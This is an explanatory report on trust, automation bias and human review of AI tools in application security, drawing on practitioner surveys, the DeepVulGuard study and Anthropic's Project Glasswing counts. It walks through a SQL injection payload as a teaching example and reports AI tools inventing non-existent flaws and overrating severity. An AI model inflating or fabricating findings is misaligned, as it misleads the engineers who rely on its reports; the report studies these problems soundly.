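# Trust, explainability and human oversight in AI-assisted application security

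## Application security work and where AI enters it

Application security (AppSec) is the work of finding, judging and fixing security flaws in the software that an organisation builds or runs. Most of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's invoice, or a form whose contents end up inside a database command. AppSec teams used automated tools long before the current wave of AI, chiefly programs that search source code for suspicious patterns. A finding is a claim, by a tool or a person, that a piece of software has a security flaw. Language models, which are AI models that read and write text and code, now raise findings too, and they also sort them, explain them and write fixes. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe each finding, and it has become harder to decide well as findings have become more fluent and more numerous.

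### Who does the work

Larger companies usually have a small central team for application security. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), one edition of a long-running study of how firms organise software security, covers 130 such companies. The team's security engineers run the tools, review designs and code, and advise everyone else. Penetration testers, with the owner's permission, attack the finished software as a criminal would, and 87.7% of the firms hired some from outside. Developers write the code and usually the fixes. Some are also "security champions", who look after security within their own teams. Outsiders, such as independent researchers and customers, report flaws they find by chance or by searching. The number of firms with a streamlined way to receive such reports rose by 15 from the year before, the largest increase for any activity in the study.

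The central teams are small for what they cover. In the 130 firms, about 3,600 specialists, helped by about 7,500 champions, served some 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications, or one specialist for every 75 developers and 27 applications. These firms care enough about software security to have their programmes measured, so the ratio is probably worse elsewhere. Digitalisation World's *BSIMM16* summarises the 2026 edition, which covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications. That is slightly more applications per developer than in 2023, although the set of firms has changed.

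Headcount is only part of the shortage. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* (McGraw, Migues and West, 2018), a edition of the same study, Sammy Migues complained that security tools needed people to be effective, and that their output was often useful only to readers who already knew the answer. Meanwhile, companies were moving to automated pipelines for building and releasing software, developers had to produce more, and budgets stayed tight. These pressures delayed fixes. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) cites earlier research in which half of all flaws took more than a year to resolve.

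By 2023, 86.2% of the firms Black Duck studied used automated code review, so teams already had plenty of machine-generated findings before language models arrived. They were short of people with the time and skill to judge those findings. An AI tool that only produces more findings therefore makes the shortage worse, but one that judges some of them well could help a great deal.

### One flaw, followed through

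Kholoosi and his co-authors divide the work into detection, assessment, repair and disclosure. An invented example shows what happens at each stage.

A small online shop has a page on which customers look up an order by its reference. The program takes whatever the customer types and pastes it between two quotation marks in a database query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ref = '[typed text]'`

This works for the reference AB123, but a visitor can type `x' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after the x closes the text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then looks for orders whose reference is x or for which 1 equals 1. The second condition is true for every order, so the page lists the names and addresses of all the shop's customers. Security people call this flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to query databases.

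The flaw is one that a static analyser (also called a SAST tool) finds. This is a program that searches source code for flaws by fixed rules, without running the code. For injection, the rules typically list where outside text enters the program, which operations are dangerous when given that text, and which functions make it harmless. The analyser traces possible routes from entry points to dangerous operations and raises a finding for any route that passes through none of those functions. Here the route runs from the search box to the query a dozen lines further down.

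A security engineer then triages the finding, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. She checks that anyone on the internet can open the page and that no other code cleans the text first. On a test copy of the shop, she types the malicious reference, and every order appears. Her input is a proof of concept because it triggers the reported flaw. She rates the flaw as serious because an attacker can get home addresses without an account, and passes it to the developers of the order page.

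One of them rewrites the query so that it contains a placeholder, and the program sends the typed text to the database separately. The database can then treat the text only as a value to look for, whatever characters it contains. The engineer retests and finds that the malicious reference returns nothing, while AB123 still returns the right order. The second test is needed because a fix that blocked every customer would also pass the first. Finally, the shop records what the flaw was, who judged it, what changed and who approved the change. It also searches its logs for signs that someone had already exploited the flaw, because it may then have to tell its customers. A company that sells software for others to install would have to warn them whether or not anyone had exploited it.

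The analyser also gets two other places in the shop's code wrong. In the order list, a function written by the shop's developers checks that the page number from the web address is a whole number before it goes into a query. The analyser has no rule for that function, so it reports a second injection flaw. This is a false positive, because nobody can carry out the attack. The other place is a nightly program that prepares a delivery list. It pastes the delivery notes that customers have saved, such as "leave with neighbour", into a query of its own, so a malicious note saved in the afternoon would take effect after midnight. The analyser treats text from the shop's own database as safe and does not report this real flaw, which makes it a false negative.

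### Three uses of AI

The simplest way to add a language model to this workflow is to use it to filter the static analyser's findings. The model receives each finding with the surrounding code, labels it as real or not, and writes a short explanation. If it works well, it identifies the whole-number check and closes the page-number finding, so the engineer has one fewer finding to read. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, describe one such research system, LLift, which examines an analyser's candidate bugs in the Linux kernel and discards those that the code makes impossible. A filter can only remove findings, so the delivery list, which the analyser never flagged, stays undetected. The filter may also mistakenly remove the order-page flaw. Liu and Gao also cite work in which general-purpose coding agents removed most of an analyser's false positives, at the risk of suppressing real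 flaws.

A second use is asking an assistant such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot about specific code. A developer pastes in the order query and asks whether it is safe, or how to rewrite it. She chooses both the question and the evidence. If she pastes the page-number query without the function that guards it, a confident answer that the code is vulnerable would be wrong, and she is well placed to see why. Any problem with the delivery list will go unreported unless someone asks about it.

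An agent, which is a language model that works in steps with tools, for example to search a code base or run tests, can do more. Given all of the shop's code, an agent could list every place that builds a query, follow a delivery note from the customer's form to the nightly program, start a test copy, save a malicious note, watch what happens and write a fix. It could find the delivery-list flaw without a hint from an analyser or a person. The engineer would receive the finding, the proof of concept and the fix together, from the same system, and she would have done none of the steps that helped her understand the order-page flaw. She would then have to base her approval on evidence the system had selected.

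### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The vocabulary for this situation comes from research on pilots and plant operators, mainly from two papers. One of them, Parasuraman and Riley (1997), sorts people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose ten of a thousand database queries are flawed, and a tool flags all ten along with one in twenty of the others. The engineer then has to read about fifty false alarms to find the ten real flaws, and may well give up on the tool even though it missed nothing. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without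 regard for human performance and leave the operator to do the rest.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, examines why people misuse and disuse automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides without fully determining it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. For a security finding, trust is the belief that the tool's output is right, and reliance is acting on that output. An engineer may doubt a filter and still accept its verdicts late on a Friday with two hundred findings left to review.

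Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do, which for a security finding means how often the tool is right. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They add two refinements that suit security tools. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and moments. The shop's engineer could reasonably trust her analyser on text that goes straight from a form to a query and distrust it on text that is stored in the database first. Any single level of trust in the analyser would be wrong for one of these cases. With a language model, she would also have to reconsider her trust each time the model changed.

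They also identify three bases for trust: performance (the tool's record), process (how it arrives at its results) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). People expect explanations to improve the calibration of trust because an explanation attached to a finding mainly gives information about process, though that information may not be true.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's wrong output or to miss a problem because the tool failed to detect it. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it for NASA with Kathleen Mosier and others, calls these errors of commission and errors of omission in *Automation*. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

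In the shop, an engineer commits an error of commission if she accepts the page-number finding without opening the function that guards the query, and a developer then wastes a morning on safe code. The same error is more serious when the model is used to filter findings. If it wrongly closes the order-page finding with a plausible explanation and the engineer agrees, customers' addresses stay exposed. The delivery list is an example of an error of omission. The engineer works through everything the analyser raised and approves the release, but nobody has looked at the nightly program. Errors of omission are harder to design against because there is no finding or explanation on the screen for anyone to question.

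Skitka's first experiment measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 among students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, although the aid led to errors that students without it rarely made.

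The same students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 to 82%, when it was really 94%, yet they still relied on it when it was wrong. This suggests that warning people about a tool's fallibility does not make them check it. Students using a joystick are very different from engineers reading code. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency, a related drop in attention when several tasks compete, affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

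Something similar happens when a language model uses the tool. Liu and Gao gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions to audit, with notes from a static analyser, some of which they had falsified. False assurances that a missing check was present cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models saw each function in isolation, so it is unknown how large the effect would be in a full code base. Still, the result is directly relevant to filters. If the analyser wrongly marked the order reference as already cleaned, the model behind it might well repeat the mistake, and the engineer would see two tools agree.

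Any use of AI in this workflow therefore raises three questions. Is the output right? Can a person tell whether it is right from the code, the proof of concept or the explanation? And does the person's check work in practice, given the workload and habits of real teams? The last two questions can have different answers. Skitka's students could tell when the aid was wrong, because accurate gauges were on the screen the whole time, but they still followed most of its wrong directions.

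## What practitioners use AI for and how much they check

Nearly all the evidence on how security teams use AI day to day comes from surveys, and companies that sell security products paid for most of them. The survey by Kholoosi and colleagues, who are university researchers, is an exception. It is smaller than the commercial surveys but gives the fullest account of what people do with AI output before acting on it.

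### Sixty practitioners describe their own work

Between March and May 2025, the researchers questioned 60 practitioners in 27 countries. About 70% held security jobs, and 60% spent more than ten hours a week on vulnerabilities. Fifty-one of the 60 (85%) had used AI tools for this work, but the group as a whole used older methods more often. On a nine-point scale from "never" to "always", the median answer was 7 for application security testing tools, such as static analysers and dynamic tools that probe a running program. It was 6 for reading code by hand, 4 for AI tools and 2 for outsourced services. The middle half of the answers about AI ranged from 2 to 7, so some respondents hardly used it while others used it about as often as the typical respondent used testing tools.

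ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the most popular AI tools. Fourteen people used ChatGPT to assess flaws and fourteen to help disclose them, while fifteen used Copilot to find flaws and fifteen to fix them. People most often reached AI tools through a web page (34% of the answers), ahead of code editors (24%) and automated pipelines or custom systems (20%). In much of this use, therefore, the person probably chose what the model saw, as the developer did when she pasted in her order query.

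The researchers also asked the 51 AI users what main role the tools played in their decisions. For 80%, AI mainly supplied recommendations that a person still had to review and validate. Another 14% said it supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6% (three people) used it to automate decisions with little human oversight. Even if the 51 had been a random sample of the profession, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 2% to 16%. Because the question was about the tools' main role, respondents among the 80% could still accept some findings without reading them.

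Kholoosi and colleagues used free-text answers to count mentions of each way people verify a language model's output. One person could contribute several mentions. Expert review, often with a second look from a colleague, had 29 mentions. Comparison with published standards had 18, while cross-checking with another tool or model and trying to reproduce the flaw in an isolated test environment had 17 each. One respondent reported judging the output "just based on my feelings".

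These checks catch different mistakes. An engineer can learn from the guidance of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, that pasting typed text into a query is dangerous, but not whether the shop's page-number query has a guard. A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and Liu and Gao's experiment suggests that a model may repeat an analyser's false assurance. Successfully reproducing the flaw is much stronger evidence. But one respondent's team treated any exploit it could not reproduce as a false positive, and under that rule a tester who gave up before midnight would dismiss the delivery-list flaw. Most of these checks start from something the model reported, so they do little to find flaws it missed.

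The respondents knew that models miss things, and their complaints included 21 references to incomplete detection. They referred more often to false positives, invented findings and exaggerated risks (31 references) and to advice that ignored the organisation's circumstances (23). Another 22 references concerned the work and expense of running the tools, such as limits on how much code a model can take in at once. There were 16 references to poor or unsafe fixes, 14 to trust, confidentiality or compliance, and 12 to the effort of human oversight. Internal policy barred one bank engineer from using publicly hosted models.

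Yet 69% of the AI users were satisfied (57% somewhat and 12% extremely), and only 10% were dissatisfied. One respondent said that Snyk AI, a commercial scanning and repair tool, had cut the time for a patch from nine hours to twelve minutes, but also described five hours of manual testing on a flaw it had reported that turned out not to matter. Users can be satisfied with a tool even if they have little trust in it, since it can save time overall even when they check everything it produces.

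The sample limits how far these results generalise. Kholoosi and colleagues recruited all the respondents on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for paid jobs. About 97% were men, 72% were under 35, and 27% worked in organisations of ten people or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that people in large or highly regulated companies may be underrepresented. They screened respondents carefully, selecting only freelancers with the site's badges for verified identity and strong performance. They also discarded seven of the 67 completed questionnaires, including three that looked as if a chatbot had written them. But they paid each participant 50 Australian dollars and announced that they would assess the quality of the answers. Freelancers depend on clients' opinions, so the respondents had some reason to present their work as careful.

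The paper's data do not establish its conclusion that organisational safeguards, such as compulsory peer review, effectively calibrate trust. The researchers did not measure how often the tools were right or how many wrong outputs the reviewers caught.

### Action without review, and the cost of reviewing

Fastly, which delivers websites and sells protection for them, got very different results on oversight. From 20 August to 3 September 2025, it surveyed 1,015 people who make or influence decisions about buying application security. Griffeth's *In AI We Trust?*, Fastly's own account of the results, reports that a third of respondents said at least half of the issues their AI tools identified were acted on without human review. The published answers add up to slightly less, at 30%, with 26% of respondents putting the share at 51 to 75% and 4% putting it at 76 to 100%. Another 26% put it at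 1 to 25%, and Griffeth does not break down the remaining 44%.

Thirty per cent is still five times the 6% who automated decisions in the academic survey, but the two questions measure different things. A team that treated AI output as advice in every decision it considered important and let a script handle the rest would belong to both the 80% who review recommendations and Fastly's 30%. Fastly also doesn't say what counts as acting on an issue. If the script only opens a ticket, a developer will probably review the finding later, but if it changes the code, review may never happen. Some respondents may have been thinking of a different action, such as blocking a suspicious visitor. One wanted AI that could better distinguish legitimate from malicious activity, which sounds more like a request about web traffic than about source code.

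Griffeth's description of the respondents as having "little to no oversight" is stronger than her figures support. Among organisations with some oversight, 66% had review checkpoints and 46% used auditing and logging. Of the respondents, 22% rated the tools' accuracy excellent, 48% good enough and 30% fair or worse. About half saw false positives at least occasionally. More than a third named lack of trust in the results as a challenge, and 23% named poor explanations of findings. So the tools take a good deal of action without review, even though respondents trust them only moderately. Griffeth attributes this to limited resources and a tolerance for risk, which is plausible, but she presents it as her own assumption.

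Surveys of people who test software support the part about resources. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), from the testing-software company Pentest-Tools.com, covers 158 practitioners who used AI tools and were surveyed that June. Among the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 88% had encountered findings that needed significant manual validation. The share of such findings was usually modest, with 61% of the 147 putting it at 5 to 25% and 27% putting it higher. But even a modest share becomes a lot of work when a tool produces hundreds of findings, so a team that intends to check everything may still fail to. One respondent spent two days on 300 findings and judged 250 of them to be junk, including duplicates, harmless code and references to published flaws that did not exist. Only 20% had a workflow that could cope with more than 500 candidate flaws from a single test, while 39% expected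 strain and 30% thought the volume unmanageable.

*The Trust Gap Behind the AI Coding Boom* (Benson, 2026) reports that two thirds of surveyed practitioners spent more than half their working week validating and reproducing findings by hand. ProjectDiscovery, which sells an AI security product called Neo, commissioned the survey of 200 practitioners in North America and Western Europe in February and March 2026. All worked at organisations with more than 500 employees and used AI to help write code.

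The respondents behind that figure were describing findings in general, not only those from AI. The sources of noise they named most often were older kinds of tool: alerts about third-party components (74%), static analysers (60%) and scanners that look for passwords and keys left in code (58%). Some of the validation was also done to persuade other people. For 59%, the work came from having to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw in their own environment before anyone would pay attention, and 54% said that developers would not act without hard evidence. More accurate AI would remove some of this work, but engineers who already believed a finding would still need evidence to convince their colleagues.

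The largest recent survey of practitioners, by the security training organisation SANS Institute (2026), covers security work in general, including watching networks for intruders, so it bears only indirectly on AppSec. It questioned 536 practitioners and, in a separate module, 57 senior leaders. Fourteen companies, including Google and Microsoft, sponsored it. Only 27% of practitioners called their use of AI mature, and most were still running trials or giving it a supporting role. The share who reported significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse, since people who use a tool for more of their work also see more of its failures. More than half said they had no formal audit framework to support the oversight expected of them.

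### What fell from 29% to 9%

In June 2026, two news sites reported a dramatic loss of trust in AI testing, under the titles *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The figure came from a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests by human testers.

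The 9% is the share of organisations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, down from 29% the year before, according to Muncaster. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), on the company's own page, describes a 20-point fall in full automation "as a preferred approach", while OODA Loop (2026) describes organisations "willing to rely" on AI-powered testing. These accounts differ on whether respondents described what they did or what they wanted. Either way, the question was about leaving all security testing to machines, which is much narrower than trust. An engineer who runs an AI scanner every night, believes nearly everything it reports and hires a human tester once a year would fall outside the 9%.

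Bright Defense's *Confidence in Automated Pen Testing Drops to 9%* (2026), a blog post by another security company, reports that 47% of respondents favoured combining automation with human testers and 44% favoured automation in lower-risk environments. With the 9% for full automation, these shares total 100%, as they would if respondents had chosen one of three answers. The combined approach had gained 22 points, which implies 25% in 2025. If the options were the same that year, 46% chose automation for lower-risk environments, close to the 2026 share. Nearly everyone who gave up on full automation would then have moved to the combined approach. This reconstruction is tentative because Muncaster gives 47% for lower-risk environments as well, which would take the total over 100%.

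Cobalt also reports that 78% of security teams had experienced false negatives from automated tools. A team can answer yes after a single miss, so the figure does not show how often the tools miss flaws. It also does not show that human testers miss fewer, since that would require asking the same question about them. Still, it is a sensible reason for a team to stop relying on automation alone, because the missed flaws were found by other means, and a team without those means would not have known about them.

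Cobalt had a commercial interest in the result. Four weeks after the press coverage, it launched a product in which AI does much of the testing and its human testers direct every engagement, as Help Net Security's *Cobalt adds Autonomous Pentest to scale application security testing* (2026) reports. Cobalt's survey had found that this combination was gaining favour. The survey may have shaped the product, or the company may have asked questions that suited its plans. The 9% figure could be accurate in either case, but both possibilities are reasons to seek the exact wording of the question.

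### Why the surveys disagree

People at different levels of an organisation see different things. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of security leaders believed that their organisation consistently fixed flaws by the agreed deadlines, but only 15% of the practitioners doing the work agreed. Given such a large gap on a fairly factual question, there is little reason to expect Fastly's buyers and the freelancers to describe human review the same way. A buyer may know the official process but not how findings are handled in practice.

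TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (2026) describes a TestMu AI survey of software developers in which 81% had merged AI-written code that they did not fully understand. Before merging such code, 55% of teams reviewed it manually and 41% ran automated checks. These figures are compatible with the 80% who review AI recommendations about flaws, because the developers were handling code they wanted to ship, whereas a security engineer's job is to look for problems. Both groups handle the same fix at different stages, so an organisation can have a careful security team and still release code that nobody fully understands.

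The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the choice of respondents. The research firm Omdia worked on two surveys in 2026 with different questions about trust in AI. Synack's *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026), from a company that sells testing by AI agents and people together, reports that 87% of 200 US security leaders trust agentic AI. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) covers a Cobalt survey from September, in which only 2% of penetration testers were comfortable letting AI carry a known exploit into a multi-step attack unsupervised. One person could truthfully give both answers, because trusting agents in general commits a leader to very little, whereas an unsupervised attack might damage a live system or reach one that the tester has no permission to touch. In the Synack survey, 93% also said that comprehensive guardrails and transparent decision-making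 were critical.

Survey percentages can also depend on how many answers each person may give. Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* (2026) reports on a survey of 200 senior leaders for ArmorCode, a security software company. Allowed to pick only one significant challenge from a short list, 40% chose the backlog of AI-generated code awaiting human review. As the article warns, this figure does not show how the other 60% regard the backlog, and they may consider it almost as serious. Fastly let people name several challenges, so its figure for lack of trust includes everyone who named that concern, even if they had a larger one.

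The sponsors' interests influence the surveys through these choices of respondents and questions. Synack, which sells agents with human oversight, found a preference for them, and SANS, which sells training, recommends urgent investment in training. A survey behind Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a clearer example. It asked testers to compare penetration testing as a service (PTaaS), which Cobalt sells, with a rival approach, bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. An outside firm ran the survey anonymously, and half of the 198 respondents also worked on bug bounties, but all of them belonged to the community of testers through which Cobalt provides its service.

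*The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous*, from the market research firm Forrester, draws on answers from 31 application security vendors and names trust as the biggest barrier to adoption, ahead of technical capability. That may be true, but vendors have a reason to blame weak sales on customers' lack of trust rather than on faults in their products. Forrester also mentions customers' doubts about accuracy and privacy, and those doubts may be correct.

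All these surveys rely on self-reports, which are a weak guide to behaviour. Many of Skitka's students, if asked, might sincerely have said that they checked the automated aid against their gauges, although they followed most of its wrong directions. The same could be true of the 80% who say they treat AI output as a recommendation. Records of how many AI findings a team rejects, or of how it handles findings known to be wrong, would be much better evidence. Kholoosi and colleagues call for long-term field studies of people working with these tools.

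### Do people use AI where mistakes are cheap to catch?

In *AI pentesting in 2026*, Pentest-Tools.com proposes a reassuring pattern in which practitioners use AI most where its mistakes are easiest to catch. The company reports the following figures for use by task.

| Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Scanning for and discovering flaws | 74.1% |
| Writing reports | 69% |
| Documenting and tracking findings | 66.5% |
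| Improving descriptions and advice on fixes | 52.5% |
| Exploiting flaws and combining them into attacks | 36.7% |
| Validating fixes and retesting | 34.8% |
| Work after a successful break-in | 25.3% |

The writing tasks fit the claim well. A tester who has just broken into the shop's order page knows what happened, so she will probably notice if the draft report names the wrong page or exaggerates the damage. When asked where the tools performed best, 62% of respondents chose the quality of reports and their usefulness to developers, while 37% chose validating exploits and producing a proof of concept.

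Scanning is the most common use of AI, but its results can be hard to check. A false positive can take hours to rule out, and survey respondents reported 250 junk findings and five hours of needless testing. A false negative is worse because the engineer can catch it only by searching the code herself or with another tool, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Respondents to the same survey most often named business logic as what AI failed to understand. For example, if the code omits a rule that a discount coupon works only once per customer, a scanner may not report the omission.

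Mistakes in exploitation are often easy to catch, since a failed attack usually produces no result, but they can damage a working system. Pentest-Tools.com itself attributes the low use of AI for exploitation to the lack of a safety net. How much harm a mistake can do explains the figures better than how easy it is to catch. A wrong scan result does no immediate harm, though it may cause problems later. Retesting doesn't fit either explanation well. It is safe on a test copy, and a person can repeat the test for a flaw like the one on the order page in seconds, yet only about a third use AI for it.

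Part of the pattern may simply reflect differences in people's jobs. The sample included security engineers and AppSec specialists as well as penetration testers. Many of them must write about findings, but fewer are likely to continue an attack after breaking into a system, and people who never do a task will not use AI for it. To test the claim properly, a survey would have to count only the people who do each task and measure how long they take to discover an AI mistake in it.

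The other surveys give mixed support to the idea that practitioners keep AI to the safe parts of the job. Vendors in Forrester's study said customers had most widely adopted AI for data analysis, summaries and recommendations of rules and responses, which leave a person to act. But a summary is easy to check only for someone who knows the source material, and people often ask for one to avoid reading it. About as many of the freelancers used the leading tools to fix flaws as to find them, although a bad fix can break working software. Practitioners surveyed by the SANS Institute are also moving quickly into riskier work, with 61% using AI in red teaming (simulating a real attacker) in 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. They may have used it mainly to plan attacks and write them up, but such widespread use makes it doubtful that they limit AI to safe tasks.

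## How often AI security findings are right

The surveys measure how accurate practitioners believe their tools are. Measuring accuracy itself requires someone to check the findings, preferably someone who also knows which flaws the tool missed. Published results vary widely. In a 2024 study, Microsoft developers judged 18% of one tool's alerts useful. By November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked from the AI company Anthropic's models. Models improved a great deal in between, but the two percentages also measure different things.

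### Rare flaws and false positives

Precision is the share of a tool's findings that are real. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the tool finds. With "true positive" for a finding that reports a real flaw, the formulas are:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision or recall alone doesn't show whether a tool is useful. A tool can have 100% precision and almost no recall if it correctly reports only one of the many flaws in a large program, and it can reach perfect recall just by flagging every line.

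Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw could be, such as database queries and file operations, and 50 of them are flawed. A tool with 80% recall finds 40 of the 50. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 harmless places, it raises 199 false positives. Its precision is 40 out of 239, or 17%, so an engineer has to read about six findings for each real flaw. If the tool flags only 0.2% of the harmless places, it raises about 20 false positives and its precision rises to 67%, although it still finds the same 40 flaws.

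The 2% in this example is the false positive rate, the share of harmless places that the tool flags. People easily mistake it for the share of findings that are false, which here is 83%. The difference matters when a vendor quotes results from a test set, because many test sets contain far more flaws than ordinary code does.

| Flaws in 10,000 places | False positive rate | True findings | False findings | Precision |
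|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 40 | about 20 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |

The first and last rows describe the same tool. It looks almost perfect on a test set in which half the examples contain a flaw, but five of every six of its findings are wrong on the ordinary program.

### From a benchmark to developers' own code

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) saw a large drop of this kind when they moved from testing a tool on a benchmark to using it on real projects. Their percentages are out of date because the tool used GPT-4, but the reasons developers gave for rejecting its output are still useful.

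The tool, DeepVulGuard, worked inside a code editor. The researchers trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on 1.3 million alerts from a static analyser and used it to flag suspicious lines. GPT-4 then checked each flagged line in its surrounding code, and developers saw only the alerts it confirmed. On a benchmark of 380 examples from open-source Python projects, the tool found only 32% of the flaws (its recall), but 80% of its alerts were correct (its precision). That precision met a threshold from earlier research, which had found that most developers tolerate up to one false alert in five.

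Seventeen Microsoft developers then ran DeepVulGuard on 1.7 million lines of code they worked on. It raised 170 alerts and suggested 50 fixes. The developers discussed 51 of the alerts from the two-stage version in detail and considered 18% of them useful. With only 51 alerts, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%, still far below the benchmark's 80%.

Missing context accounted for 51% of the alerts. In one case the tool warned that a function could redirect users to a malicious website, because the address came from a variable that it treated as user-controlled. The developer knew that the address came from an internal database that outsiders could not change. In another 31%, the tool misread harmless code, for example by treating ordinary fixed text as a password. The researchers point out that most participants wrote TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of the training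 data.

The developers considered 25% of the 24 DeepVulGuard fixes they discussed useful. They rejected 21% because the fix did not suit their code base and another 21% because it did not remove the flaw. In 17% the tool inserted the new code incorrectly, 8% broke something that had worked, and 8% were placeholders containing instructions instead of working code. One alert concerned a room number that a web page passed to the database. The developer wanted the fix to simply check that the value was a number, or to use a sanitizing function the project already had. DeepVulGuard instead wrote a new function that removed script tags, which would not stop SQL injection.

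About 30% of participants said they lost trust in the tool after frequent false positives, but 53% said they trusted its alerts and 59% said they would keep using it. They were unusually well informed, since they knew the code and more than half had experience building static analysis tools. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted more of the alerts.

### What the large counts of 2026 measure

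In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source software, and pays six security firms to check some of the findings. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard.

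| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any human check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that an outside firm has tried to reproduce |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainers have released a fix |
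| Identifiers issued | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That would be the precision of the whole search only if the reviewed findings were typical, but Anthropic sends the findings that appear more serious for review first. The firms have not reviewed about 83% of the candidates. Overall precision could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all of those are false, to 99%, if all are real. It is probably much closer to 99%, but the dashboard's figures are not enough to determine how close.

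"Real" also has a broad meaning here. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings include duplicates of known flaws, as well as bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. A second report of the same real flaw counts as correct but doesn't help the maintainer.

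The models are better at judging whether a vulnerability is real than how severe it is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, covers 23,019 candidates from Mythos alone, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but they agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The gap between the model's ratings and people's was wider when maintainers did the rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A team that prioritised findings by the model's severity ratings would therefore start with a group in which nearly half should be ranked lower.

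Few of the reported flaws have a fix. In May, 97 of 1,596 (6%) had one, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share was 12%. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number suspicious and objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to understand the data. Anthropic says that maintainers are overloaded, that they usually have 90 days before details become public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. This is plausible, and findings can be accurate even if few have been fixed. Still, a fix is the best sign that the people who know the code accept a finding, and most of the reported findings don't have one.

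Outsiders can do some limited checking with a ledger of hashes that Anthropic has published since May. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, outsiders can check that it matches the earlier hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, which helps settle who found it first, but it doesn't prove that the finding is correct.

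Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger about five months into the project and found 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. He took this as a reason to doubt the high confirmation rate, but it is a weak one, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and it gets a new hash. The mismatch between those 202 fixes and the 421 on Anthropic's dashboard at the time gave him a stronger reason for concern. He also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer received five Mythos findings, and one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. Five findings in one project can't overturn a result based on thousands, but they show that a high average guarantees little for any single maintainer.

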